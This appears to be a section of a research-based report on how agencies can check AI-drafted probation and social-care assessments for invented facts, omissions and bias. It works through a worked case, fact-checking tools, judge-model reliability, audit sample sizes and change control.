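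A second reader is likely to miss many of the same errors as the first, because both see the same fluent text and neither sees the missing fact. If the second reader independently caught 60% of the 200 errors that the first one missed, 80 would remain, but without that independence the number would probably be higher. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews missed as many unannounced events as people working alone, and followed as many wrong prompts. The team manager in Victoria who signed off the report about the doll was also a second reader.

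A second reader would probably do better with different information. Someone who listened to Mr A's meeting and listed the important facts before seeing the note would have a real chance of finding the Sunday visit. This means doing much of the work twice, so agencies could reserve it for the cases with the most at stake. For everyday use, the most practical check seems to be for the officer to list the important facts before reading the draft, because this takes a few minutes and is aimed at omissions, though it still needs a proper trial.

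### Can a duty to review make matters worse?

Ben Green's experiments with Yiling Chen found that people use risk scores poorly. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green argues that people mostly can't do what oversight rules ask of them. The rules then legitimise faulty tools, because officials and the public believe that someone is catching the mistakes. Before agencies adopt a tool, Green would require them to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

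The British minister's "human in the loop" answer about faulty asylum summaries fits this description. Review duties can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Officers in Warren must attest to the whole of each narrative even though they need to write only 10% of it. If an error gets through, the officer looks careless, while the managers who chose the tool and set the workload can say they required a check.

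Defenders of review can reply that weak review is much better than none. In the example above, reviewers who catch 60% of errors prevent 300 faulty reports, and those who catch 30% prevent 150. Removing the tool wouldn't eliminate errors either, since officers also forget things and make mistakes. The students in the flight task did better overall with the aid than without it. And because someone has to sign the report, Mr A's lawyer has a person to question.

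This reply is right about keeping review, but it doesn't justify using a poor tool just because officers will review its drafts. An agency could accept both arguments by requiring officers to check every draft and assuming, until measurements show otherwise, that they will miss many of the errors. It would then have to judge the tool by the reports officers sign, including the errors that remain.

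## How can errors in a single assessment be found?

Checking a draft in three passes is more reliable than reading it from top to bottom, because a model's errors usually look plausible and are easy to miss in a single read. The reviewer first compares each claim with the case record, then searches the record for facts that the draft leaves out, and finally checks whether the conclusion still follows from the corrected facts.

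Suppose that Mr A's probation officer has to reassess the risk to his former partner, Ms B, and that the relevant part of the record consists of six items:

1. Court record, January: Mr A pleaded guilty to assaulting Ms B. He punched her twice in the face in the home they shared.
2. Ms B's police statement, January: "He had never threatened me before that night."
3. Criminal record: two earlier convictions, for common assault in 2017 and criminal damage in 2021.
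4. Employer's letter, March: Mr A has worked full time at a warehouse since 1 March.
5. Attendance log, April to June: Mr A came to all six supervision meetings and was late for three.
6. Transcript of a supervision meeting, June: "I've got my own flat now. I went back to the house on Sunday to fetch some tools."

A language model turns this into five sentences:

> Mr A punched Ms B twice in the face in the home they shared, and he had threatened her before. He has two earlier convictions and a history of heavy drinking. He has since found full-time work and moved into his own flat, but he has disengaged from supervision. The risk of a further assault on Ms B is medium, and alcohol treatment would do most to reduce it.

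### From the draft to the record

The officer starts by splitting the draft into single claims, because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. Splitting also makes the verdicts more consistent. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), clinicians compared AI-written hospital summaries with patients' records, and agreed with each other on 88.5% of single claims but only 84.7% of whole sentences.

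The officer then looks in the record for the passage behind each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or absent. A claim is absent if nothing in the record supports or contradicts it.

| Statement in the draft | Source passage | Verdict | Effect on the risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| He punched Ms B twice in the face | Item 1 | Supported | Raises it |
| This happened in the home they shared | Item 1 | Supported | Little by itself |
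| He had threatened her before | Item 2: "He had never threatened me before that night" | Contradicted (reversal) | Raised it wrongly |
| He has two earlier convictions | Item 3 | Supported | Raises it |
| He has a history of heavy drinking | None | Absent (invention) | Raised it without evidence |
| He has full-time work | Item 4 | Supported | Lowers it |
| He has moved into his own flat | Item 6: "I've got my own flat now" | Supported, but only by his own account | Lowers it if true |
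| He has disengaged from supervision | Item 5: came to all six meetings, late for three | Absent (inference written as fact) | Raised it more than lateness justifies |

The last sentence of the draft is a judgement, so it has to wait for the third pass.

A claim that is missing from the record may still be true. Mr A may drink heavily, and the officer may know this from a conversation that nobody wrote down. If so, the officer should add the conversation to the record, with its date, before using it. Otherwise the officer has to remove the claim from the draft, but it is still worth asking Mr A about his drinking.

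Checking every claim in an assessment is slow. The clinicians in the *VeriFact* study spent 1,618 hours giving three verdicts on each of 13,290 statements, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. At that pace, checking an assessment with 100 claims would take about four hours. An officer who knows the case should be much faster, but few officers have time to check everything. It makes sense to begin with claims about violence, threats and contact with the possible victim, since errors in these are most likely to change the decision.

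### From the record to the draft

The table has no row for the Sunday visit because every row starts from something in the draft, and the draft doesn't mention the visit. A more careful officer wouldn't have produced that row either. This check can't detect omissions, so even a draft that said only "Mr A works full time" would pass it.

To find omissions, the officer has to start from the record. The officer takes a fixed list of risk and protective factors, writes down what the record contains on each one, and only then looks at the draft. The list could come from whichever structured professional judgement guide the agency already uses. A short version for Mr A might look like this:

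| Factor | In the record | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Previous violence | Assault on Ms B, conviction for common assault | Present, but without the type of conviction |
| Threats | None before the assault, according to Ms B | Reversed |
| Contact with the possible victim | Went back to the house on Sunday | Missing |
| Alcohol and drugs | Nothing | Invented |
| Weapons | Nothing | Nothing |
| Work and housing | Full-time job; says he has his own flat | Present |
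| Response to supervision | Came to all six meetings, late for three | Overstated |

The list makes the visit easy to see and also reveals gaps in the record. For example, neither the record nor the draft mentions weapons, which may only mean that nobody asked. Because no fixed list covers everything, the officer should finish by looking for any other fact that could change the decision, such as a text message.

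A draft can also include a fact but put it in the wrong place. If the model had written "he has collected his tools from the house" under a heading about housing, an officer checking only that each fact appears might accept it. The visit belongs in the discussion of risk because it may have brought Mr A into contact with Ms B.

If officers have time for only one of these two passes, medical evidence favours searching for omissions. Hudon (2026), in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, cites a comparison of hospital discharge narratives written by physicians and by GPT-4 Turbo. The model made fewer unsupported statements than the physicians (0.23 per narrative against 0.31) but about twice as many omissions (1.75 against 0.86). In a 2026 evaluation of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2 of 100 summaries contained invented information and 25 had an omission.

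### Does the conclusion still follow?

The officer can test each of the two parts of the draft's conclusion by checking which facts it depends on. The recommendation of alcohol treatment depends entirely on the invented claim about drinking, so the officer has to remove that recommendation.

The "medium" rating is harder to assess. The false threats and the drinking made Mr A look more dangerous, while the missing visit made him look less so. The officer can't calculate how far these errors offset each other, so "medium" may be right only by luck. Even if the rating stays the same, the plan has to change, because anyone who followed the draft would have sent Mr A to alcohol treatment and done nothing about his going back to the house.

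The officer should therefore rate the risk again from the corrected facts instead of asking the model to repair its own conclusion.

### When an accurate quotation misleads

A claim can match its source word for word and still be wrong about the case. Suppose the June transcript had also contained this: "'I'd never go near her again.' That's what I told the police, but half my stuff is in that house." A draft that quoted only the first sentence would use Mr A's exact words but convey nearly the opposite of what he meant.

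Real systems make this kind of mistake. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial AI note-takers. In one consultation, a clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but two of the products recorded that the patient had received it. A reviewer who searched the transcript for the treatment and stopped at the first match would have marked the claim as supported.

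A reference can be real and still mislead. When Raina and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to assess human rights cases, every paragraph number it cited was real, but in one case it relied on a Turkish court's finding that a higher court had since overturned. The model also cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the human rights court cited about 13. Extra references, even correct ones, make it harder to see which ones matter.

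The officer can catch most such errors by reading the sentences before and after the passage, checking who is speaking, and looking for later entries on the same subject. Later entries matter because an allegation that police recorded in March and withdrew in May will still match the March entry exactly.

### Software that checks claims

Software can do much of the comparison between draft and record. Chung and colleagues' system, VeriFact, follows nearly the same steps as the officer. A language model splits the draft into single claims and the patient's record into single facts. A search retrieves the facts most relevant to each claim. The model then compares the claim with those facts, marks it as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

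In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock. The system marked this as not supported because the notes showed that they had intubated him for a procedure. Checking only whether he had been intubated would have missed the error. Risk assessments contain many similar claims about causes, such as "he lost his job because of his drinking".

VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' final verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, and Fox and colleagues cite 93.2% for a later evaluation. Clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%, so Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the software, because the final verdict came from a majority vote and adjudication, which removes individual mistakes. A careful clinician would also agree with that verdict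 more often than with a single colleague.

A high rate of agreement can also hide poor performance on false claims. If 90 of 100 claims are sound, a checker that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the false ones. False claims also seem to be harder for people to judge. Where at least one clinician had answered "not supported", the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. Selecting disputed claims automatically lowers agreement, but this is still very low. An agency buying such a system should therefore ask what share of false claims it catches.

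In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that flagged 88% of the sentences clinicians had identified as unsupported in 46 medical documents. The system has a model rate each sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), then averages the ratings. If "a history of heavy drinking" received four ratings of "unsupported" and one of "partly supported", it would score 0.1.

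The system flags every sentence that scores at or below a cut-off. The cut-off is set using documents with known errors, so that the system should miss an unsupported sentence in at most 15% of documents. To meet this target on five kinds of medical text, it flagged between 8% and 24% of sentences, which leaves a reviewer far less to check than a whole draft. But 15% is an average over similar documents. The rate could be much higher for a particular group, such as people who speak through an interpreter, and an agency would have to reset the cut-off using its own records. GPT-5 also labelled the errors used to set the cut-off. Clinicians checked a sample of its labels, and agreement about individual unsupported sentences was relatively low, even among the clinicians.

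Agencies that can't send files to an outside supplier can instead run an entailment model on their own computers. This is a model, often a small one, that judges whether one text follows from another. Bedi and colleagues found that local models of this kind could meet the same target but flagged more sentences for people to check.

If the model links each sentence to its source as it writes, an invented detail such as the heavy drinking tends to stand out because no passage supports it. But the model could easily cite the attendance log for "he has disengaged from supervision", so someone still has to read the log to check that it supports the claim. Hudon recommends such links for any AI-written chronology or summary in forensic work, along with a human check of every material statement.

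An agency can also have the model write several drafts from the same record and compare them. If only one of five drafts mentions heavy drinking, the model probably invented it. Comparison can also reveal omissions. If three of the five drafts mention the Sunday visit, an officer who was given one of the other two can see that it was left out. The method fails when the model makes the same error in every draft. Using different products only partly solves this, since two of the three note-takers that Fox and colleagues tested recorded the same retracted treatment.

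### Software that looks for omissions

Software is much worse at finding what a draft leaves out than what it adds or alters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this with pairs of medical notes, one sound and the other with a single planted error. When the error was an addition or alteration, a model given the transcript ranked the flawed note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the task setup. When the error was an omission, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question and taking repeated votes made little difference. The likely reason is that a missing fact leaves no text to examine, which is also why the officer's first table failed.

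Results improved when the system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, much as the officer did with the list of factors. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of sound notes. If 200 of 1,000 drafts had an omission, this method would flag about 74 of them and miss the other 126. It would also flag about 50 sound drafts. Both methods did badly when the fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another, like the tools under the housing heading.

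*OmitEHR* instead learns what matters from past practice. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would cover in a summary. A language model then checks whether a new draft covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. On the 25 hospital summaries discussed earlier, clinicians confirmed more of *OmitEHR*'s suggestions than of those from a method that used a language model both to choose what was important and to check the draft. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost at most 13 cents. The researchers did not measure how many omissions the system missed, because that would have meant reading every record in full.

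A probation service could train a similar system on its thousands of old reports, but the system would learn officers' habits along with their expertise. The Australian pre-sentence reports on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people hardly mentioned culture, so a system trained on them would rarely flag when a report left it out. A fixed list of factors at least lets the agency decide what belongs in a report.

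Bedi and colleagues' system can find about 90% of omissions (again as labelled by GPT-5), but on long records it does so by showing the reviewer most of the text. For one set of discharge summaries, it selected an average of 236 of 359 source sentences. Using it on Mr A's full file would be little better than rereading the file.

Even so, such a tool may help people find omissions. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians, the share of omissions found rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the tool, and the reviews took no longer. The 79.0% apparently includes omissions that the tool highlighted, since the share clinicians detected themselves rose only to 60.3%.

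People who review without help may be no better at catching false statements than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites an experiment in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of each type of error.

### Can another model mark the whole assessment?

Asking a second model to judge the assessment instead of following these steps can go badly wrong, as a Polish experiment shows. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models sit the qualifying exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on an invented case. The official examiners marked the papers out of 100, with a pass mark of 50, and the researchers also had GPT-4o mark them.

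| Paper written by | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a smaller Polish model | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o passed all three papers and barely distinguished the worst from the others. Its marks differed most from the examiners' on the use of legal provisions, where the examiners gave every paper zero and GPT-4o gave every paper 28, even though it had the correct legal analysis to compare them with. It mostly missed the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners named, commenting instead on more superficial features. The examiners admitted that the papers had seemed convincing to them too at first glance.

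Three papers and one marker are a small test, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Current models would probably mark more strictly, but newer evidence still doesn't support relying on them alone. The AI graders that agreed only weakly with law students in the human rights study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. (The correlations were 0.16 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect, partly because the students gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, which left little variation to match.)

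Using a panel of models helps less than it seems to. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, examined panels of 5 to 17 models on five sets of questions with known answers. The majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Even unanimous agreement did not guarantee a correct answer, since every model chose the wrong answer on one item.

The researchers therefore estimate how unreliable each verdict is without knowing the right answer. Their score rises when the panel has no clear preference, when a model's answer differs from what the others' answers would predict, and when trivial changes, such as swapping the order of the options, alter the answers. On a test of spotting invented content, the panel was wrong on 19% of all items but on only 8% of the half with the lowest scores. An agency could use such a score to decide which claims an officer checks first,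 but it couldn't treat the low-scoring half as safe, since about one in 12 of those verdicts was still wrong.

The instruction given to a reviewing model can matter more than the choice of model. Fox and colleagues asked the same model to review the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject any suspected error that it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a more lenient instruction. A model checking Mr A's draft might therefore accept "he has disengaged from supervision" as a fair reading of three late arrivals or flag it as unsupported, depending on a sentence in the prompt. Either verdict is of little use unless the agency has decided how far an assessment may go beyond the record and has tested the instruction on many cases.

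Models are more useful as checkers when they are asked a narrow question, such as "Does item 5 support the claim that Mr A has disengaged from supervision?" The model can compare one claim with one item, and the officer can verify the answer in seconds, whereas an overall mark of 85 contains no specific claim for the officer to verify.

### Separating fact, report and inference

Forensic psychiatrists already have a standard for writing reports that others can check. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law requires them to distinguish verified from unverified information. Under Canadian guidance, a report should also document omissions, disclose its limitations and show how its opinions follow from its data. Hudon writes that the standard also means separating facts from inferences and impressions.

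The record may support a claim that has not been verified. "He has moved into his own flat" passed the first check because Mr A said so in June, but nobody has confirmed it. The officer could confirm it with a tenancy agreement or a home visit. Until then, the assessment should attribute the claim to Mr A.

In this form, the corrected assessment of Mr A might read:

> The verified facts are that Mr A pleaded guilty to assaulting Ms B, whom he punched twice in the face in the home they shared (item 1), has earlier convictions for common assault and criminal damage (item 3), has worked full time since 1 March (item 4), and came to all six supervision meetings between April and June, three of them late (item 5). Two accounts are unverified: Ms B told police that he had never threatened her before that night (item 2), and Mr A says that he has his own flat and went back to the house on Sunday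 to fetch some tools (item 6). The record does not show whether Ms B was at the house on Sunday or whether he plans to go back, and it contains nothing about alcohol, drugs or weapons. The officer infers that if Mr A has moved out, there are probably fewer occasions for conflict, but that his visit to the house shows the move has not ended them. The officer assesses the risk of a further assault on Ms B as medium. The risk would rise if he kept going back while she was there, and would probably fall if someone else collected his belongings.

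This version is longer than the model's draft and less pleasant to read, but Ms B or Mr A's lawyer can see which statement to dispute. If Ms B reports that she and Mr A argued on Sunday, the officer knows which inferences to revisit. If the agency keeps the original draft and the two tables, a later reader can also see what the officer changed and why.

The headings don't protect against errors unless someone checks what the model writes under them. A model using this form could put "he has disengaged from supervision" under verified facts, with a link to the attendance log, which would make the error look more trustworthy.

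Hudon would go further and keep AI out of the inferences, an approach he calls "AI around the report". A model may organise documents, build a chronology and summarise records with links to their sources, but the expert forms and writes the opinion. He acknowledges that little research directly addresses AI in forensic reports, so his recommendation is partly a judgement based on neighbouring fields. Writing the inferences without AI would take Mr A's officer little time, since that section is only four sentences long.

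## How can an agency test the system across many cases?

An officer can check every sentence of a draft against the record and still miss a bias that runs through all the drafts. Suppose a model tends to write that men "are unable to" wash themselves and that women "need some help with" washing. Either phrase could be a fair summary of the same note, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time would find nothing to correct. The pattern shows up only when someone compares hundreds of drafts, and by then the agency may have been giving men more care for months.

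### Changing one fact in hundreds of records

The counterfactual test described earlier for Mr A's file also works on a large scale. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied it to descriptions of need that social workers in a London council had written about older people between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3, a model from Meta, rewrote each description with only the person's sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" with the same reduced mobility and the same one-bedroom flat. This produced 617 matched pairs. Four models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, making 29,616 summaries. (LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), the university's press release, calls these 29,616 pairs, but there were half as many.)

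Two of the models, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024. The other two, BART and T5, were from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Gemma differed most between the sexes:

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

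Gemma often used "despite" to say that a woman was coping. From one pair of identical records, it wrote that the man had a complex medical history and poor mobility, and that the woman was independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for diagnoses that were not in the records and found only 18, so the differences came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men.

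Some pairs differed a lot, but the average gap was tiny. Across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each sex, men got one extra physical health term in every five or six summaries, which no reviewer could notice from ordinary casework.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, but it had also tidied and rewritten all the input texts, which may have made its task easier. The benchmark models fell in between, with some differences in what they included. Both 2024 models were small versions that are now well out of date, and LSE notes that it is unclear which models councils use. Rickman argues that managers who read such summaries might give women less care. That seems plausible given how strongly wording affected the clinicians who decided whether to discharge "Mr. Jones", but the study analysed only the text and did not test its effect on care decisions.

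Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the person's sex would have changed the situation. The results are therefore weak evidence about cases like Mr A's. An agency that handles such cases also needs pairs of records for which the output *should* change, such as Mr A's record with and without his Sunday visit. A model that wrote the same reassuring paragraph about everyone would pass any test in which the output should stay the same.

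### Race, ambiguity and how to design the test

A British experiment compared risk ratings by language models with ratings by people. Between July and December 2024, people recruited mainly through online police communities gave over 600 ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, to invented reports of missing people. The reports varied the missing person's age, sex and ethnicity, how long they had been gone, and whether this was out of character. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, rated the same kind of report. The better ones came within 0.6 points of the human ratings on average. But all seven showed some racial bias, while the human raters showed no significant racial bias.

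The finding about the models is probably firmer than the finding about people. The researchers could run a model 20 times on every report, but they had only about 600 human ratings across four ethnic groups, or roughly 150 each, so they could easily have missed a modest human bias. Police may also treat groups unequally without reacting to race itself, which a test that changes only the word "Black" can't detect. In research on missing-person investigations, youth and care orders, which are more common among Black missing people, were associated with lower risk ratings. Mental health concerns, which police more often recorded for white people, were associated with higher ratings.

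All of those models are now old. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models read invented emergency calls and assigned each call one of five priority levels. The calls came in 15 pairs, in English and Mandarin, and the two calls in each pair differed only in someone's sex, race, or Muslim dress or name.

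When the caller described violence in progress, these details shifted the priority by an average of only 0.015 levels. When the call was ambiguous, such as one about a man with a backpack standing near a monument, the average shift was 0.207 levels. Most risk assessments are much closer to the ambiguous call. An agency should therefore fill its test set with borderline cases, because almost any model would pass a test of obvious ones.

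The direction of the bias also varied. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about an abandoned bag by 0.39 levels but lowered that of the call about the monument by 0.23. An agency that averaged the two shifts would get 0.08 and might conclude that the model was nearly fair. The agency needs to report the size and direction of the shift for each kind of case. It also needs to test every language its staff work in, since differences by sex were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English.

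The way a test signals race can also change the result. Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) had models choose which missing-person cases deserved news coverage. The models chose people labelled "Black" or "Latino" more often than those labelled "white" or "Asian", but this difference largely disappeared when only names indicated race. Real case files contain both labels and names, so a good test would include each separately.

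An agency can also count phrases in real drafts, which takes less work and can be done continuously. Calder and colleagues warn that models may repeat victim-blaming language from officers' statements. The agency could count phrases such as "chose to stay with him" each month and check whether they become more common or appear more often for one group. A difference wouldn't prove bias, because the groups' circumstances may differ, but it would help the agency choose which drafts to read.

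### How many assessments to check

To find out how many finished assessments contain a material error, which counterfactual tests don't measure, an agency has to draw a random sample and check each assessment against the case record in both directions, as Mr A's officer did.

The sample size depends on the error rate the agency wants to rule out. If 2% of assessments contain a material error, the chance that *n* assessments contain no such error is 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 149. An agency that checks 149 assessments therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

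Suppose instead that the agency has checked 300 assessments and found no errors. The true error rate might still be above zero. The highest rate that reasonably fits this result is about 1%, found by solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for *p*. If more than 1% of assessments were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. For any sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

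The number of assessments an agency produces hardly affects how precisely a random sample can estimate the error rate. A sample of 300 is about as informative about 1.5 million meeting summaries as about 15,000. But even if an audit finds no faults in 300 summaries, the true fault rate could still be 1%. In a national system that produces 1.5 million summaries, that would mean 15,000 faulty ones, which could do a lot of harm.

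These calculations assume that the auditors notice every error, and the evidence on human review makes that unlikely. If they catch only some, the agency has to check more assessments or accept a weaker conclusion:

| Share of errors the auditors catch | Checks needed to find one error at a 2% rate | Highest plausible error rate after 300 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 249 | 1.7% |
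| 30% | 498 | 3.3% |

A simple random sample also contains few high-stakes cases. Suppose an agency writes 10,000 assessments a year, of which 500 support a parole decision or the removal of a child. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 of these. The agency could instead check 150 high-stakes assessments and 150 routine ones. If it found errors in 9 of the high-stakes assessments (6%) and 3 of the routine ones (2%), the estimated overall error rate would be 2.2%, because routine assessments make up 95% of the total. Dividing the 12 errors by 300 would give 4%, nearly double the correct estimate.

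The same method can also use software. Researchers have trained language models on about a million written accounts of police stops to judge whether each stop was legal. An agency could use a similar screen to flag suspicious assessments and have people check many of them. People would still need to check a random sample of the assessments the software passed, since those may contain omissions it can't detect.

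Comparing error rates between groups takes far more checking. If 4% of assessments are faulty for one group and 2% for another, an agency would need to check about 1,100 assessments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a good reason to use counterfactual tests for bias, since each pair provides its own comparison.

Two auditors should code each assessment independently, without knowing whether AI helped write it. How often they disagree shows how clearly the agency has defined a material error. The clinicians who judged omissions from hospital summaries agreed on only about half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed, so a single auditor's count could be very unreliable.

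Double coding also lets an agency roughly estimate how many errors both auditors missed. Suppose one auditor finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second auditor found 12 of the first one's 20 errors, a catch rate of 60%. If that rate holds for all errors, the 15 errors the second auditor found are 60% of the total, so the total is 25. Together the two found 23, so they missed about two. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as omissions are.

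Auditing meeting notes would take a small share of a large agency's staff time. Listening to a forty-minute recording and checking the note might take an hour, so if two auditors each checked the same 300 notes, the audit would take 600 hours. That is about 0.1% of the 450,000 hours a year that the British government expects Justice Transcribe to save. Auditing full assessments that draw on a long file would take several times longer. Both kinds of audit require the agency to keep enough recordings and source documents to check against.

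### Comparing narratives with what happened

Assessments can match the record perfectly and still misjudge who is dangerous. To test for this, an agency has to convert the written assessments into data it can count. Two coders, who don't know what happened later, read each assessment and rate the risk as low, medium or high using written definitions. They also record the kind of harm predicted and the period the assessment covers, because a shoplifting charge does not confirm a warning that Mr A may assault Ms B. If the coders often disagree about the risk level, judges probably do too. Coding is easier if the assessment form requires a risk level alongside the text, though someone should still check that the two match.

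Suppose the results for 1,000 people look like this:

| Coded risk | People | Recorded assaults within two years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Medium | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| High | 100 | 12 | 12% |

People in the "high" group seem slightly less dangerous than those in the "medium" group. The difference could be chance, since 12 assaults among 100 people are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 20%. It could also be decision dependency, the problem that made high-need children look safe in the child protection example. If courts put most "high" people under no-contact conditions or kept them in custody, those measures may have prevented assaults and made the assessments look wrong.

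Closer supervision can have the opposite effect. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that a higher risk classification leads to more surveillance and enforcement, which produces data that seem to confirm the classification. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups commit an assault, but only one group is closely supervised. If the authorities learn of 60% of the assaults in the supervised group and 30% in the other, the recorded rates will be 12% and 6%. A "high" label could then look well founded even if the model had assigned it at random.

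Unrecorded harm can also hide a bias against victims. If women from one community rarely call the police, a model that understates the danger to them will appear accurate. Hospital records and confidential surveys of victims would help, although a woman who is afraid to call the police may not answer a survey either.

Medicine often has a clearer answer to compare with. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the sex in 50 real patients' notes and compared GPT-4o's suggested diagnoses with the actual diagnosis at discharge. The discharge diagnosis helps show which of two answers is better, which a swap alone can't do. An agency has no equivalent of a discharge diagnosis for checking an assessment of how dangerous Mr A is.

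Agencies can still improve the comparison by recording which protective measures were in place and comparing people who had the same ones. Before introducing a tool that rates risk, they can also run it for a few months without showing officers the results. Its ratings then can't affect anyone's supervision, although officers' own decisions will still affect the outcomes.

To learn whether the tool changes what happens to people, an agency needs a comparison group, such as offices that start using it six months later, and it should choose at random which offices go first. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises considering evaluation as early as possible in the design. The best time to set up this comparison for Justice Transcribe has passed, because every probation officer already has the tool. The ministry could still randomise its next big change,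 such as by giving a new summary template to half the offices first.

### Retesting after every change

An agency that tracks what happens to people over two years will probably change the model, the prompt or the template before the results are in, so the results will apply to a system that no longer exists. Change control deals with this by requiring every new version to pass a fixed set of tests before anyone uses it on real cases.

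This is necessary because models differ. In the experiment with emergency calls, the most biased model shifted its priorities about eight times as much as the least biased. Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year and described women very differently. A supplier that replaced one with the other could change how thousands of reports portray women without changing how the software looks to officers.

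A test set might contain 200 cases, some invented and some anonymised. For each one, experienced staff list the facts that a draft must include and the claims it must not make. Mr A's six-item record would be a good test case, because a sound draft has to mention the Sunday visit and must not mention heavy drinking. Some cases should come in pairs that differ only in sex, race or one important fact. The agency runs each case several times because the output varies. It then compares the results with those of the current version.

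It should decide beforehand which results would stop the change. The numbers below are only illustrations:

| Result on 200 cases | Response |
|---|---|
| Any invented or reversed threat of violence | Block the new version |
| A required fact missing in 16 or more cases | Block the new version |
| Share rated "high" moves by more than 5 percentage points | Find out why before release |
| Matched pairs differ more than they did under the current version | Find out why before release |

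The threshold of 16 allows for chance. If the current version omits a required fact in 5% of cases, an equally good new version would omit one in about 10 of the 200 cases, but sometimes in 12 or 14. It would reach 16 only about 4% of the time. If the new version's omission rate had doubled to 10%, it would reach 16 about 86% of the time. The test would usually miss a smaller increase, such as from 5% to 6%, so an agency that wants to detect one needs a much larger test set.

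Fixed tests also lose their value if people start writing prompts to pass them. The agency can keep some cases secret from whoever edits the prompt, and add a new case whenever an audit finds a kind of error the tests didn't cover. It should rerun the tests on a schedule because a supplier may update a model without saying so.

An agency may still have to stop using a system that passed its tests if an audit or a complaint reveals a serious fault. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues recommend that probation adopt a framework that provides for withdrawing a tool if harms emerge. Someone needs the authority to withdraw it, and staff need an alternative ready. The Dutch probation service had no alternative ready when inspectors warned it about OxRec.

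### What agencies measure now

Agencies mostly measure time saved and staff satisfaction. In November 2026, the government published England's first national guidance on AI in social care, along with figures from a pilot in Swindon. According to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), administrative time there fell by 63%. The average assessment conversation went from 90 minutes to 30, and writing it up went from four hours to 90 minutes.

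The government presented the shorter conversations as a benefit. They may be one if they are shorter because social workers no longer stop to take notes. But a social worker who spends an hour less with someone may also ask fewer questions, and would then have less to write up. An agency could distinguish between these explanations by auditing what the assessments contain, but not from timings alone.

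The Ada Lovelace Institute found the same emphasis in its study of note-taking tools in social work. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that councils' evaluations concentrated on efficiency rather than the effect on people who receive care. Parker adds that tight budgets push councils towards quick, light-touch pilots, and that buyers have no detailed information on how tools compare on accuracy or bias.

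Central government also had limited information about how councils use these tools, so the Department for Education's *AI & technology in children's social care* asked for evidence in March 2026. In a survey in late 2025, 79% of the 110 English councils that replied were using AI in children's services, and 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services, according to Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing*.

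Courts and legal advice services have a similar gap. *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes a 2026 review by the legal researcher Holli Sargeant of civil and family justice, mainly in England and Wales. Sargeant counted 45 AI tools in use or development, only seven of which had any public evaluation. Most evaluations examined technical performance and efficiency. The review found that they had not yet measured the outcomes that matter most to the people concerned, such as fairness.

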